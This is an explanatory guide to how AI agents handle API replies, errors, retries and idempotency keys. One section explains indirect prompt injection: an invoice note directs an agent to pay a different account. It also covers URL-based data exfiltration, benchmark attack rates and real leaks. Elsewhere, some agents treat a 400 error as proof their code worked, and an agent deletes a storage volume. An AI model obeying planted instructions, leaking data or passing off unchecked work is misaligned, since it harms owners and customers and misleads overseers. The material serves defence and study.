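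An agent should not keep trying after a 401, a 403 or a declined card. The harness may renew an expired token if the owner has set it up to do so, but the model should not search the computer for another token. After a decline, an agent that keeps trying might charge Dana's other card or split the $49 into smaller sums, and she agreed to neither. Bandlamudi and colleagues classify 4xx codes as access problems, which is too coarse here because the agent should try again after a 422 but not after a 403.

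The harness should handle waiting. The `Retry-After` header gives a number of seconds or a date, and a few lines of code can wait that long and resend the identical request without running the model. If the header is missing, the usual method is to double the pause after each refusal and add a small random delay, so that many clients don't all retry at once. Other 5xx codes are harder to handle because a server can fail after it has charged the card, so the harness has to check whether the charge exists before it sends another.

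### Why the model needs the error body

Many tools reduce every failure to a short message such as "Request failed". Compare that with a full reply:

```
HTTP/1.1 422 Unprocessable Content
Content-Type: application/json

{"error":{"code":"amount_too_small","field":"amount",
 "message":"Amount is in cents and must be at least 50.",
 "received":49}}
```

A model can identify the field and the cause from this error body. If it receives only "Request failed", it has to guess whether the amount, the customer or the invoice was at fault. It may retry with a different customer, and if the service accepts that request, the wrong customer is charged. Hiding the body therefore prevents the model from fixing the error and encourages it to change details that were correct.

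Bandlamudi and colleagues found that agents sometimes called a tool over and over, often after an uninformative message such as "Bad request" or "Missing body". This happened in 11% of 134 test cases with one ticketing service's tools. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers added an example of correct input to each tool's description, probably because fewer requests failed. They did not test how much clearer error messages would help, and their models date from 2024.

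The harness should still remove access tokens and internal server details from an error before passing it on, but keep the error code, the field and the explanation.

### Two tests of how agents handle replies

Stripe built a benchmark to test whether agents can write software that uses its API. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, by Liang and Ho, describes 11 environments, each with a code base, a database and keys for Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. The agents had a terminal, a browser and a search tool for Stripe's documentation. In most tasks, automated tests ran the finished software, and some also checked that the right payment records existed at Stripe.

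Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four full-stack tasks, which cover both the server and the page a customer sees. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises about particular Stripe features. Because the tasks differ, the scores can't be used to rank the two models. Both models date from late 2025. Liang and Ho also point out that a mostly correct payment integration is a failure, so a human engineer still has work to do even at 92%.

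In one task, the agents had to upgrade Stripe's software library without changing what the program did. Some tested their work by sending a request with a made-up customer ID, and took the resulting 400 error as proof that the program worked. The error showed only that the program was running and could relay an error, because the code that handles a real customer never ran. In a better run, the agent first created test customers and then made requests about them, so it knew what data a correct program should return.

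The other test measures how agents cope when replies go wrong. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, simulated scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and inserted a program between the agent and its tools. At random, this program returned an error in place of the real reply, or altered the reply. Code then checked whether the task had ended in the right state, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger. To compare types of fault, Gupta ran 20 tasks twice with each of two agent designs, which gives 80 runs per type:

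| Fault inserted | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 of 80 | 98.75% |
| Partial replies | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| Mixture of faults | 77 of 80 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits (429) | 75 of 80 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but only four runs separate the best result from the worst, and chance could easily produce that gap. The reported score with no faults was 96.88%, lower than the score with timeouts. The description of the failures is more useful than the ranking. After a rate-limit error, some agents gave up on the task when they only needed to wait, which is a good reason to have the harness handle the waiting. The experiments used only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models.

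The program could insert changed schemas among its faults, but Gupta did not test them separately. A schema changes when a service renames a field or alters its type, for example from `"amount": 4900` to `"amount": "49.00"`. Gupta reports that the resulting errors carried over into later calls, as expected when a model builds each request from the previous reply. The harness can catch many such changes by checking replies against a schema, just as it checks arguments. A developer then has to keep the check up to date, because it will also reject harmless changes.

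### Instructions hidden in a reply

A reply can be accurate, complete and in the right format and still be dangerous, because the service may be passing on text that a stranger wrote. Suppose the agent also pays the business's bills, and the owner types "Pay the printer's invoice". The agent opens the invoice with a tool and receives this:

```json
{
  "supplier": "Northside Printing",
  "total": "$120.00",
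  "account": "4417",
  "notes": "(text telling AI agents to pay a different account)"
}
```

If the model follows the note, the money goes to whoever wrote it. This is prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text in the data an agent reads for an instruction. Researchers call this form indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent, and direct when the attacker types into the conversation. The owner might not notice anything odd in the invoice, since a document or web page can contain text that software reads but a screen does not show.

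The weakness arises because a language model receives everything as text and has no formal way to separate instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. A developer can mark the invoice as data and train the model to respect the mark, but the model still processes both kinds of text in the same way, so the mark does not guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the invoice.

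The model also cannot ignore every instruction in a document. "Pay within 30 days and quote reference 88" comes from a third party, but the agent needs it to pay the bill properly. The risk extends to replies from services the owner trusts. The payment service is reliable, but customers choose the names and notes it stores, so a stranger could sign up as a customer and put an instruction in the name field.

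### AgentDojo's banking tasks

AgentDojo, published in 2024, became a standard test for this problem. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated applications and places an attacker's text where an outsider could realistically have put it. Its banking part has 11 tools and 144 cases, which pair each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 attacker's goals. One user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker's goal is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

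After each run, code inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The four applications had 629 cases in total. GPT-4o, the most capable model in the first version of the study, carried out the attacker's goal in nearly half of them when the attack used one fixed style of message. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task when they tried it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the collection now has over 900 combinations.

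Fixed tests of this kind have since become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score at or near the maximum on the commonly used ones. Newer tests use human attackers or models trained to attack, and both try again when an attempt fails.

### Attack success rates in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, also runs a benchmark that measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

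The July figures below come from Anthropic's own publication on Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The December figures are from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

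| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 |

The gap between 2% and 94% is far too large to be an accident of the test, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Small differences are weaker evidence, because the July and December figures may come from different versions of the benchmark. Outsiders also can't check the test items, which Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps private, though this does stop developers from training on them.

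Attack success rates also vary with the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that single attempts by the same firm's automated attacker in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

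According to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the newer GPT-6 Sol is 97.13% robust against indirect attacks and 99.99% robust against direct ones. If OpenAI used the same tests, the 2.87% failure rate against indirect attacks would be a modest improvement on 3.77%.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and the limits of using it to compare models. The firm collected 85 recordings of agents at work, each with a place where an outsider could insert text. It replays a recording up to that place, inserts an attack, and lets the tested model continue. A model may behave oddly when it continues another model's work. Gray Swan also trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work better against some models than others.

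An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate of each one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rate as 4.7% for one strong attack. The formula then predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap suggests that some situations are much harder to exploit than others, so repetition helps an attacker less than the formula predicts, though it still helps a lot. Someone who can email invoices to a business can try as often as they like.

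Some recent results are better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. A model that failed in about 2% of such scenarios could still plausibly pass all 129, and new attacks may differ from the tested ones. The same article notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

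### How a request that only reads can leak data

An attacker can do harm even without a payment tool, because any URL the agent requests can carry data. When the agent searched for Dana, for example, it sent `?name=Dana` to the payment service as part of the URL. The server that receives a request can record the whole address, even if it returns nothing useful.

A hidden instruction can lead an agent to put a customer's details into a web address on the attacker's server and fetch it. The details leave the business as soon as the harness sends the request. It is a GET request that changes nothing in any account, and a log may show only that the agent opened a web page. Some chat programs also load images in the model's answer automatically, so an image address can leak data without a tool call.

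This has happened in real products. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported a similar attack on xAI's assistant Grok. A user only had to ask Grok to summarize a web page for it to send personal information to an address the attacker controlled. Grok was still leaking data when the report appeared, although xAI had known of the flaw since June.

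A leak requires private data, text from a stranger, and a way to send a request to a place the stranger can read. A bookkeeping agent that opens invoices and has web access has all three, even if its payment tool is switched off.

### Defences and what they cost

Limiting which hosts an agent can contact removes the last of these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists configurable network access among its protections, along with a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent runs. For the bookkeeping agent, the list of allowed hosts could contain only the payment service and the accounting software. The agent could then no longer follow a link in an invoice or look up a new supplier, and someone would have to add each new site by hand.

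The sites on the list also have to be chosen carefully, because an agent could still send data out through a file-sharing site that accepts uploads from anyone. The list doesn't protect the payment of the printer's invoice either, because a diverted payment goes through the payment service, which has to be on the list.

A second approach keeps untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent chooses. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version, in which the model selects its tools based on the user's request before it reads any outside data. An agent asked to summarise emails would have the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It doesn't work when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the user's task and the attacker's goal require the same tools, as they did in 17% of the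 cases. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs the same payment tool that an attacker would use to steal money.

A stricter version uses two models. One reads the invoice but has no tools, and may return only a few fields, such as an invoice number and a total. The other chooses the action and never sees the invoice's text. The harness has to reject free text in the fields, because it could carry the hidden instruction to the second model. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions, applies a more general idea called information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data by its origin and uses the label to enforce rules on where the data may go, whatever the model decides.

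Such designs make an agent less flexible, since an agent that cannot read a supplier's note cannot act on a legitimate one. They also leave the content of the data open to manipulation. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that leads the reading model to recommend that hotel. In an invoice, the equivalent would be a false account number in the account number field.

Another defense is a detector that scans each reply for signs of an attack, but it can also stop the agent from doing legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags. Under one type of attack, it blocked slightly more injections than the best alternative, but the agent finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. If an attacker adds a hidden line to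 a genuine invoice, such a detector may prevent the theft but also discard the invoice, leaving the bill unpaid.

The alternative in that experiment was PIPETTE, which trains a model to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against two small models. One of the models also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.95%, up from 61.86%). Attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 especially vulnerable cases.

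The researchers also found that training on more attacks can produce a weaker defence. In the vulnerable cases, up to 47.5% of new attacks succeeded against a model trained on 7,132 successful attacks, compared with up to 27.5% for a model trained on 4,282 from a different tool. The larger collection probably contained many rewordings of the same few tricks. With only 40 cases, the exact gap is uncertain, but testing an agent against thousands of attacks is weak evidence of safety unless the supplier also reports how many were distinct.

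Finally, the harness can check each action just before the tool runs. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a second model for this and measures both how many attacks it stops and how many user tasks still succeed. One of its test sets includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a guard that blocks everything scores badly. A guard model adds time and expense to every call, and an attacker can try to mislead it because it also reads text.

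For payments, ordinary code is the stronger check. Before it pays the printer, the harness can look up Northside Printing in the business's records and compare the account number and the expected total. No wording in the invoice can change the result, provided the agent is not allowed to edit the records. An access token that permits only small payments would limit the loss if the check failed.

The check creates extra work when a supplier is new or changes banks, because someone has to confirm the supplier's details by a route other than the invoice, such as a phone call to a known number. It also does not detect a real supplier's bill for work that was never done. Such a bill requires no prompt injection and can fool a human bookkeeper too.

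## What a request changes: safe, idempotent and reversible actions

How much checking a request needs depends on what it changes and whether anyone can undo it. The HTTP standard defines two relevant properties, safe and idempotent, but has no term for reversible actions.

The standard by Fielding and colleagues defines a method as safe if its meaning is only to read, so a client that uses it isn't requesting any change. The server may still change something itself. *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, in MDN's reference for web developers, gives the examples of keeping a log and counting visits. "Safe" is narrower here than in everyday speech, since a safe request such as GET can still leak a customer's details to a stranger.

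A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. Setting Dana's address to 12 Mill Lane is idempotent, but adding $49 to her bill is not. MDN's *Idempotent* notes that a client can resend an idempotent request if the first one may not have arrived. The replies may differ even though the effect is the same. For example, a second request to delete a file may return a 404 error because the file is already gone.

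An action is reversible if a later action can restore the previous state. This table compares four common methods. The values for GET and DELETE come from IANA's official *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), and those for PUT and POST come from MDN.

| Method | Usual meaning | Safe | Idempotent | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch something | Yes | Yes | Nothing to reverse |
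| PUT | Replace something with the data sent | No | Yes | If someone kept the old version |
| DELETE | Remove something | No | Yes | If the service keeps deleted items |
| POST | Submit something for the service to act on | No | Not guaranteed | Depends on the action |

The last column depends on the service because the request carries no information about what the service keeps. Two storage companies may receive the same `DELETE /files/77`, and one may move the file to a trash folder for 30 days while the other erases it at once.

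An action can have one of these properties without the others. Deleting a file ten times has the same effect as deleting it once, so the action is idempotent, but it may be impossible to reverse. Creating a draft email is neither safe nor idempotent, because ten requests produce ten drafts, but the extra drafts are easy to delete. A developer therefore can't rely on idempotence alone to judge how risky an action is.

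### Why the method is a poor guide to risk

If an agent's harness let every GET request through and asked the owner about everything else, it would interrupt harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. The rule is similar to one in the HTTP standard, which says that browsers and other programs acting for a user should distinguish safe methods from unsafe ones, so that the user can learn of an unsafe action beforehand.

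Many harmless requests use POST. In GraphQL, a query language for APIs, the client writes what it wants in the body and usually sends everything to one URL. According to GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP*, a server must accept POST both for queries, which read, and for mutations, which change data. It may also accept GET for queries, but it doesn't have to. Reading an invoice and deleting it can then look like this:

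```
POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
{"query":"query { invoice(id: \"1042\") { total } }"}

POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
{"query":"mutation { deleteInvoice(id: \"1042\") { ok } }"}
```

An MCP client sends every `tools/call` request to the MCP server as a POST, whether the tool looks up a customer or charges her. A harness has to parse the request body to tell which kind of call it is.

Other APIs use POST for searches because a GET request has to fit its filters in the URL, where they can exceed length limits and end up in server logs, and where nested conditions are hard to express (InfoQ, 2026). A POST request can carry the filters in its body, but other software then has to assume that the request changes something. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new method, QUERY, which carries a body like POST but is safe and idempotent. A search for all of Dana's unpaid invoices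 since March could be sent as `QUERY /v1/invoices`, and a harness could recognise it as a read. The standard only appeared in June 2026, so agents will have to deal with searches sent as POST for years.

A service that changes data on a GET request is more dangerous, for example if opening a link ending in `?do=delete` deletes something. The standard requires site owners to disable such actions for safe methods, but it cannot prevent them. A Korean developer's commentary, *RFC 9110*, gives the example of a site that logs people out on a GET request. A browser that fetches pages in advance to save time can then log a user out without a click. An agent that opens every link on an administration page to see what is there could do much more damage.

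### What MCP's tool annotations tell a client

Since the method reveals so little, MCP lets a server attach annotations to each tool that describe what it does. Model Context Protocol (2026) set out the four behavioural ones in March, with the value a client should assume if the server gives none:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
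| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or data | True |

The defaults describe the worst case, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that might delete things. In practice, many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients usually use the annotations to decide when to ask the user. A client might run a read-only tool immediately, but before calling a tool that deletes files, it might list those files and wait for approval.

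The annotations have no field for whether an action is reversible or costs money. A charge adds a payment record and destroys nothing, so the developer of `create_charge` could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false, as could the developer of a tool that sends email. A client that asks for approval only when a tool is marked destructive would run both without asking, so a business that uses MCP for payments needs its own list of tools that require a check.

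Annotations also depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the server, since a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When developers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The protocol ended up calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of its development kits, likewise says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server.

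Most clients don't make this distinction and trust any server the user has installed. This is weak protection, because the user probably installed the server for what it can do and never saw the annotations. Read-only access tokens and network blocks still work when an annotation is false. Annotations are still useful to a company that runs its own servers, where a wrong one is more likely to be a mistake than a trick.

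### Preview, delay, undo and compensation

A developer can soften an action's effect in four ways, which differ in when they work and what they leave behind.

A preview, such as the earlier dry run of Dana's charge, shows what a request would do before anything happens. It doesn't help once the real request has been sent.

Delaying an action leaves time to cancel it. An email program can hold each message for 30 seconds, or an agent's harness can hold all messages until the whole task has finished. If the agent finds a mistake in that time, it can cancel the message before the recipient sees it. Similarly, a business can ask the bank to reserve $49 on a card, then collect or release it later. But the agent has to continue without the result of the delayed action. For example, it cannot include a charge reference in Dana's receipt before the charge has happened.

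True undo puts things back as they were, which requires someone to have kept the old state. Version histories do this for documents, and trash folders do it for deleted files. The harness can sometimes do it too, by copying a record before changing or deleting it. Undo also gets harder with time. If the agent overwrites Dana's address and restores it an hour later, the record is correct again, but a parcel may already be on its way to the wrong house.

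Compensation is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a holiday and then has to cancel because one booking fails. The agent can release the flight at no cost, but the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the agent cannot unsend the confirmation email.

Suppose the agent charges the wrong Dana $49 and refunds her the next day. By then her bank has sent her an alert, and she may have called to complain or blocked the card. The payment service may keep the processing fee, at the business's expense. If she had only $60 in her account, a $30 phone bill could fail before the refund arrives, and the phone company or the bank might add a penalty that the refund does not cover. The refund request can also fail if, for example, she has closed the account. The two amounts cancel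 out in the business's books, so someone who looks only at the balance would find nothing wrong.

### GoEX, an early runtime with undo

Several research groups have tried to build these methods into the harness, so that they do not depend on the model to apply them. An early proposal, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code for it beforehand. An agent should therefore act first, it argues, provided the user can undo the action or knows the limit of the damage.

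GoEX uses the version-control program Git to undo changes to files. For databases, it can wait to commit a change until the user accepts it, or have the model write a reverse operation and test both operations on a small copy of the database. Web APIs are harder because the agent has no access to the service's internal state. When the user wants to undo a request, GoEX checks a table that pairs actions with their reversals. If it finds no entry, it has the model write one, then records whether the reversal worked. The reversal must also match the details of the original action. For example, to reverse `send_slack_message`, the call to `delete_slack_message` must delete the right number of messages.

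Patil and colleagues accept that, with this design, the model may get each reversal wrong once. That is tolerable for a Slack message but not for a large payment. A developer who needs a guarantee can fill in the table by hand and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, GoEX limits the damage by giving the agent only the credentials that the task requires. It selects credentials by checking whether the user's instruction contains the name of a service. This check is crude, because "Don't tell anyone on Slack" would also match and give the agent Slack credentials. Patil and colleagues reported no measurements, so GoEX is best read as a design proposal.

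### Atomix and Cordon, which hold actions back

Two systems from 2026 rely more on holding actions back than on undoing them. Both use the idea of a database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect (commit) or are all dropped (abort).

In Atomix, a developer assigns each tool to a class. Actions that the harness can reverse, such as a database edit, run immediately. Atomix holds actions that can wait, such as writing a local file, and applies them at the end. It also holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and notifies the agent that the message is queued. If the transaction aborts, for example because the task fails, Atomix discards the queue and reverses or compensates for the actions that already ran, starting with the most recent.

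It also deals with agents that get in each other's way. Atomix gives each transaction *T* a number e(T), with later ones getting higher numbers, and keeps a counter called a frontier for every resource *r*, such as an invoice. The frontier reaches a number only when all lower-numbered transactions on that resource have finished. *T* may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource *r* that *T* read or would change.

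Suppose one agent is cancelling invoice 1042. A second agent, which started later, has read that the invoice is unpaid and prepared a reminder to Dana. Atomix holds the reminder until the cancellation has finished. It then detects that the invoice has changed since the second agent read it, so it drops the reminder and has that agent start again.

In the clearest test of Atomix, agents tried to send 500 emails in tasks that then failed or became outdated, so none of the emails should have gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues compared several methods, which they had rebuilt in their own software:

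| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Separate reserve and confirm steps, written for the email tool | 0 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

In tasks that succeeded, every method in the main comparison delivered all 500 emails. Atomix's zero follows from its design, since a message that never leaves the queue cannot reach anyone. The last row is more informative because it shows that the protection depends on a developer putting each tool in the right class.

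Atomix's advantage was less clear when tools failed at random. With faults in 30% of calls, GPT-4.1 using Atomix finished 57% of 30 online-shop tasks without leaving stray changes. Restoring a saved state and repeating the steps reached 53%, a difference of one task, while six other alternatives reached between 0 and 7%.

Whether to class a charge as reversible is debatable. Mohammadi and colleagues count refundable purchases as reversible at a cost, but transfers as irreversible. If the developer classes Dana's charge as reversible, Atomix charges her card at once and refunds her if a later step fails. If the developer classes it as irreversible, Atomix waits until every other step has succeeded. Waiting is better for the customer because if the task fails, no charge or refund appears on her card. The harness can add the charge reference to the receipt afterwards.

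*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a shadow copy of the files and holds external actions in an outbox. The system also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. Before it commits, it checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the owner's policy. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a Slack message. Each step looks ordinary, but the system can block the message because its record links the text to the key. In another, a clean-up command stays inside the permitted folder, but the system aborts it because the number of deletions exceeds a limit.

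Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all of them. Imitations of nine existing kinds of defence, each tested on five workflows, stopped 14 in total, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows cover five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is little evidence of how it handles risks without a rule. Cordon did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Agents solved 90.0% of one benchmark with it and 87.5% without it, and they solved all of a second benchmark in both cases. When the user approved every risky step, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

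In tests of undo, Cordon reversed five kinds of failed job three times each, and the work could continue in all 15 cases. Git's ordinary restore command ignores files that Git does not track, so it typically left 73 differences in the files, and the work could not continue in any of the 15 cases. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 cases and failed where the job had changed file permissions.

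### Where the protection ends

Neither system can recall a request once it has left for an outside service. Cordon then only keeps a record for people to act on, and after a crash it resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Both systems also miss requests that bypass them. For example, if the model writes a script that contacts the payment service directly, the charge skips the queue and goes through unless the network blocks it.

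A task with two irreversible actions can also be left half done. Suppose the agent has to pay a supplier and then email a notice to a customer. The harness releases the payment, but the email server keeps rejecting the notice. The harness can then only report which action succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no software on the agent's side can prevent this, because both outside services would have to offer a way to prepare an action and confirm it later. If the order doesn't matter, a developer can reduce the harm by having the harness start with the action that is more likely to fail.

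Atomix holds actions but leaves developers to check whether they make sense. If the agent picked the wrong Dana and nothing else fails, Atomix will release the charge as planned.

### Six common requests

The table shows how these properties apply to requests a bookkeeping agent might send. An idempotency key, explained in the next section, is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request.

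| Request | Safe | Idempotent | Way back | Most useful precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a balance | Yes | Yes | None needed | Limit where the agent can send the data |
| Update an address | No | Yes, if it sets the whole address | Write the old address back | Save the old address first |
| Charge a card | No | Only with an idempotency key | Refund, which is compensation | Preview it, then hold it until other steps succeed |
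| Refund the charge | No | Not guaranteed | A new charge, if the customer agrees | Check what the business has already refunded |
| Send an email | No | No | None; a correction is compensation | Delay it |
| Delete a storage volume | No | Yes | Restore a backup | Confirm that a separate backup works |

Refunds need more care than they usually get, because a mistaken refund sends money out of the business and the customer may not agree to pay again. If an agent requests a full refund twice, the service will often reject the second request because it would return more than Dana paid, but two requests for a $20 partial refund can both succeed.

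A company may keep its whole database on a storage volume, which is a virtual disk. A single short request can delete the volume. The deletion is idempotent, but the company can recover its data only if a backup survives, and none will if the service stores them all on the volume or deletes them along with it. The section on authorisation describes how an agent came to send such a request at the software company PocketOS. A provider could make this mistake far less damaging by keeping deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them.

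## Timeouts, retries and double charges

Suppose the harness sends the $49 charge for invoice 1042, gets no reply within 30 seconds, and gives the model a timeout error. Unlike a declined card or a 422, which comes with an explanation, a timeout has no status code or body, so the agent cannot tell whether the charge happened.

### What a timeout can hide

Three different things may have happened at the payment service:

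| What happened | Example | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The request never ran | The connection broke before the request arrived | Send it again |
| The service charged the card, but the reply never arrived | The connection broke just after the charge | Do nothing |
| The service is still working on the request | The customer's bank is slow to answer | Wait |

The agent receives the same error in all three cases because the harness returns it when its own timer runs out, regardless of what the payment service did.

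A 500 error comes from the service, but like a timeout, it leaves unclear whether the request took effect, so Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown.

The agent can look for the charge, for example with `GET /v1/charges?invoice=1042`. If the charge is in the list, the agent can stop. If the list is empty, either the request never ran, and the agent should retry it, or the service is still processing it, and the agent should not.

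### The cost of blind retries

Suppose a business sends 10,000 charges of $49 each, and 100 of them time out. In 60 of those cases the service has already charged the card, in 5 it is still processing the charge, and in 35 the request never ran.

If the harness simply sends all 100 requests again, the number of double charges is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.65 = 65, and customers overpay by $3,185. If it never retries, 35 invoices worth $1,715 stay unpaid. The other two rows in this table are the subject of the rest of the section:

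| Response to a timeout | Double charges | Invoices left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | 65 | 0 |
| Never retry | 0 | 35 |
| Look for the charge, and retry if it is missing | 5 | 0 |
| Retry with the same idempotency key | 0 | 0 |

The table covers only cases in which the first retry gets a response. During an outage, the same request may time out repeatedly, so a harness that retries three times could charge one card four times.

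According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide for developers, it is relatively simple to perform an action at most once or at least once. A client can ensure that the action happens at most once by never repeating its request, or at least once by resending the request until it receives a reply. Making the action happen exactly once usually requires help from the service.

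### How an idempotency key works

The service could try to spot duplicates by comparing requests, but identical requests are not always mistakes. HTTP Toolkit gives the example of two requests to pay Julian $5 for cider. The second may be a retry, or someone may be buying another cider. An idempotency key lets the client state which it is. The client makes up an identifier for the payment and sends it along:

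```
POST /v1/charges HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json
Idempotency-Key: invoice-1042-payment-1

{"customer":"cus_207","amount":4900,"currency":"usd","invoice":"1042"}
```

When the request arrives, the service looks up the key in its records. There are four possibilities:

1. If the key is new, the service records it, charges the card and saves the reply.
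2. If it has already finished a request with this key, it returns the saved reply and does not charge the card.
3. If a request with this key is still running, it returns a 409 error, and the client should wait and try again with the same key.
4. If the key came with different data before, the service refuses the request.

The harness can now respond to every timeout by sending the identical request again. If the original never ran, the retry makes the charge. If the original succeeded, the harness receives the reply it missed, with the reference `ch_581`. If the original is still running, the harness receives a 409, which means it should wait.

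### Stripe's rules

Real services differ in the details, and Stripe even has different rules for the two versions of its API. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* sets out those for version 1, which covers most of its services, and Stripe's *API v2 overview* compares the two:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that accept a key | POST | POST and DELETE |
| Repeat after a success | Returns the saved reply | Changes nothing and returns an updated reply |
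| Repeat after a failure | Returns the saved error | Tries to finish the work without repeating its effects |
| Period in which a repeat is protected | 24 hours | 30 days |

In version 1 of its API, Stripe compares the data in a repeated request with the original and returns an error if they differ. This protects the business when a model changes the data between attempts. For example, if an agent first requests a charge of 4900 cents and then retries with 49 under the same key, Stripe will not make a second charge.

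Stripe saves a result only once it has started to carry out the request. If it rejects a request because a field is invalid or the client has sent too many requests, it saves nothing, so the client can fix the problem and use the key again. Once it has started, it saves errors too, including 500 errors. A harness that keeps retrying with the same key will then get the same 500 each time, even if the charge went through.

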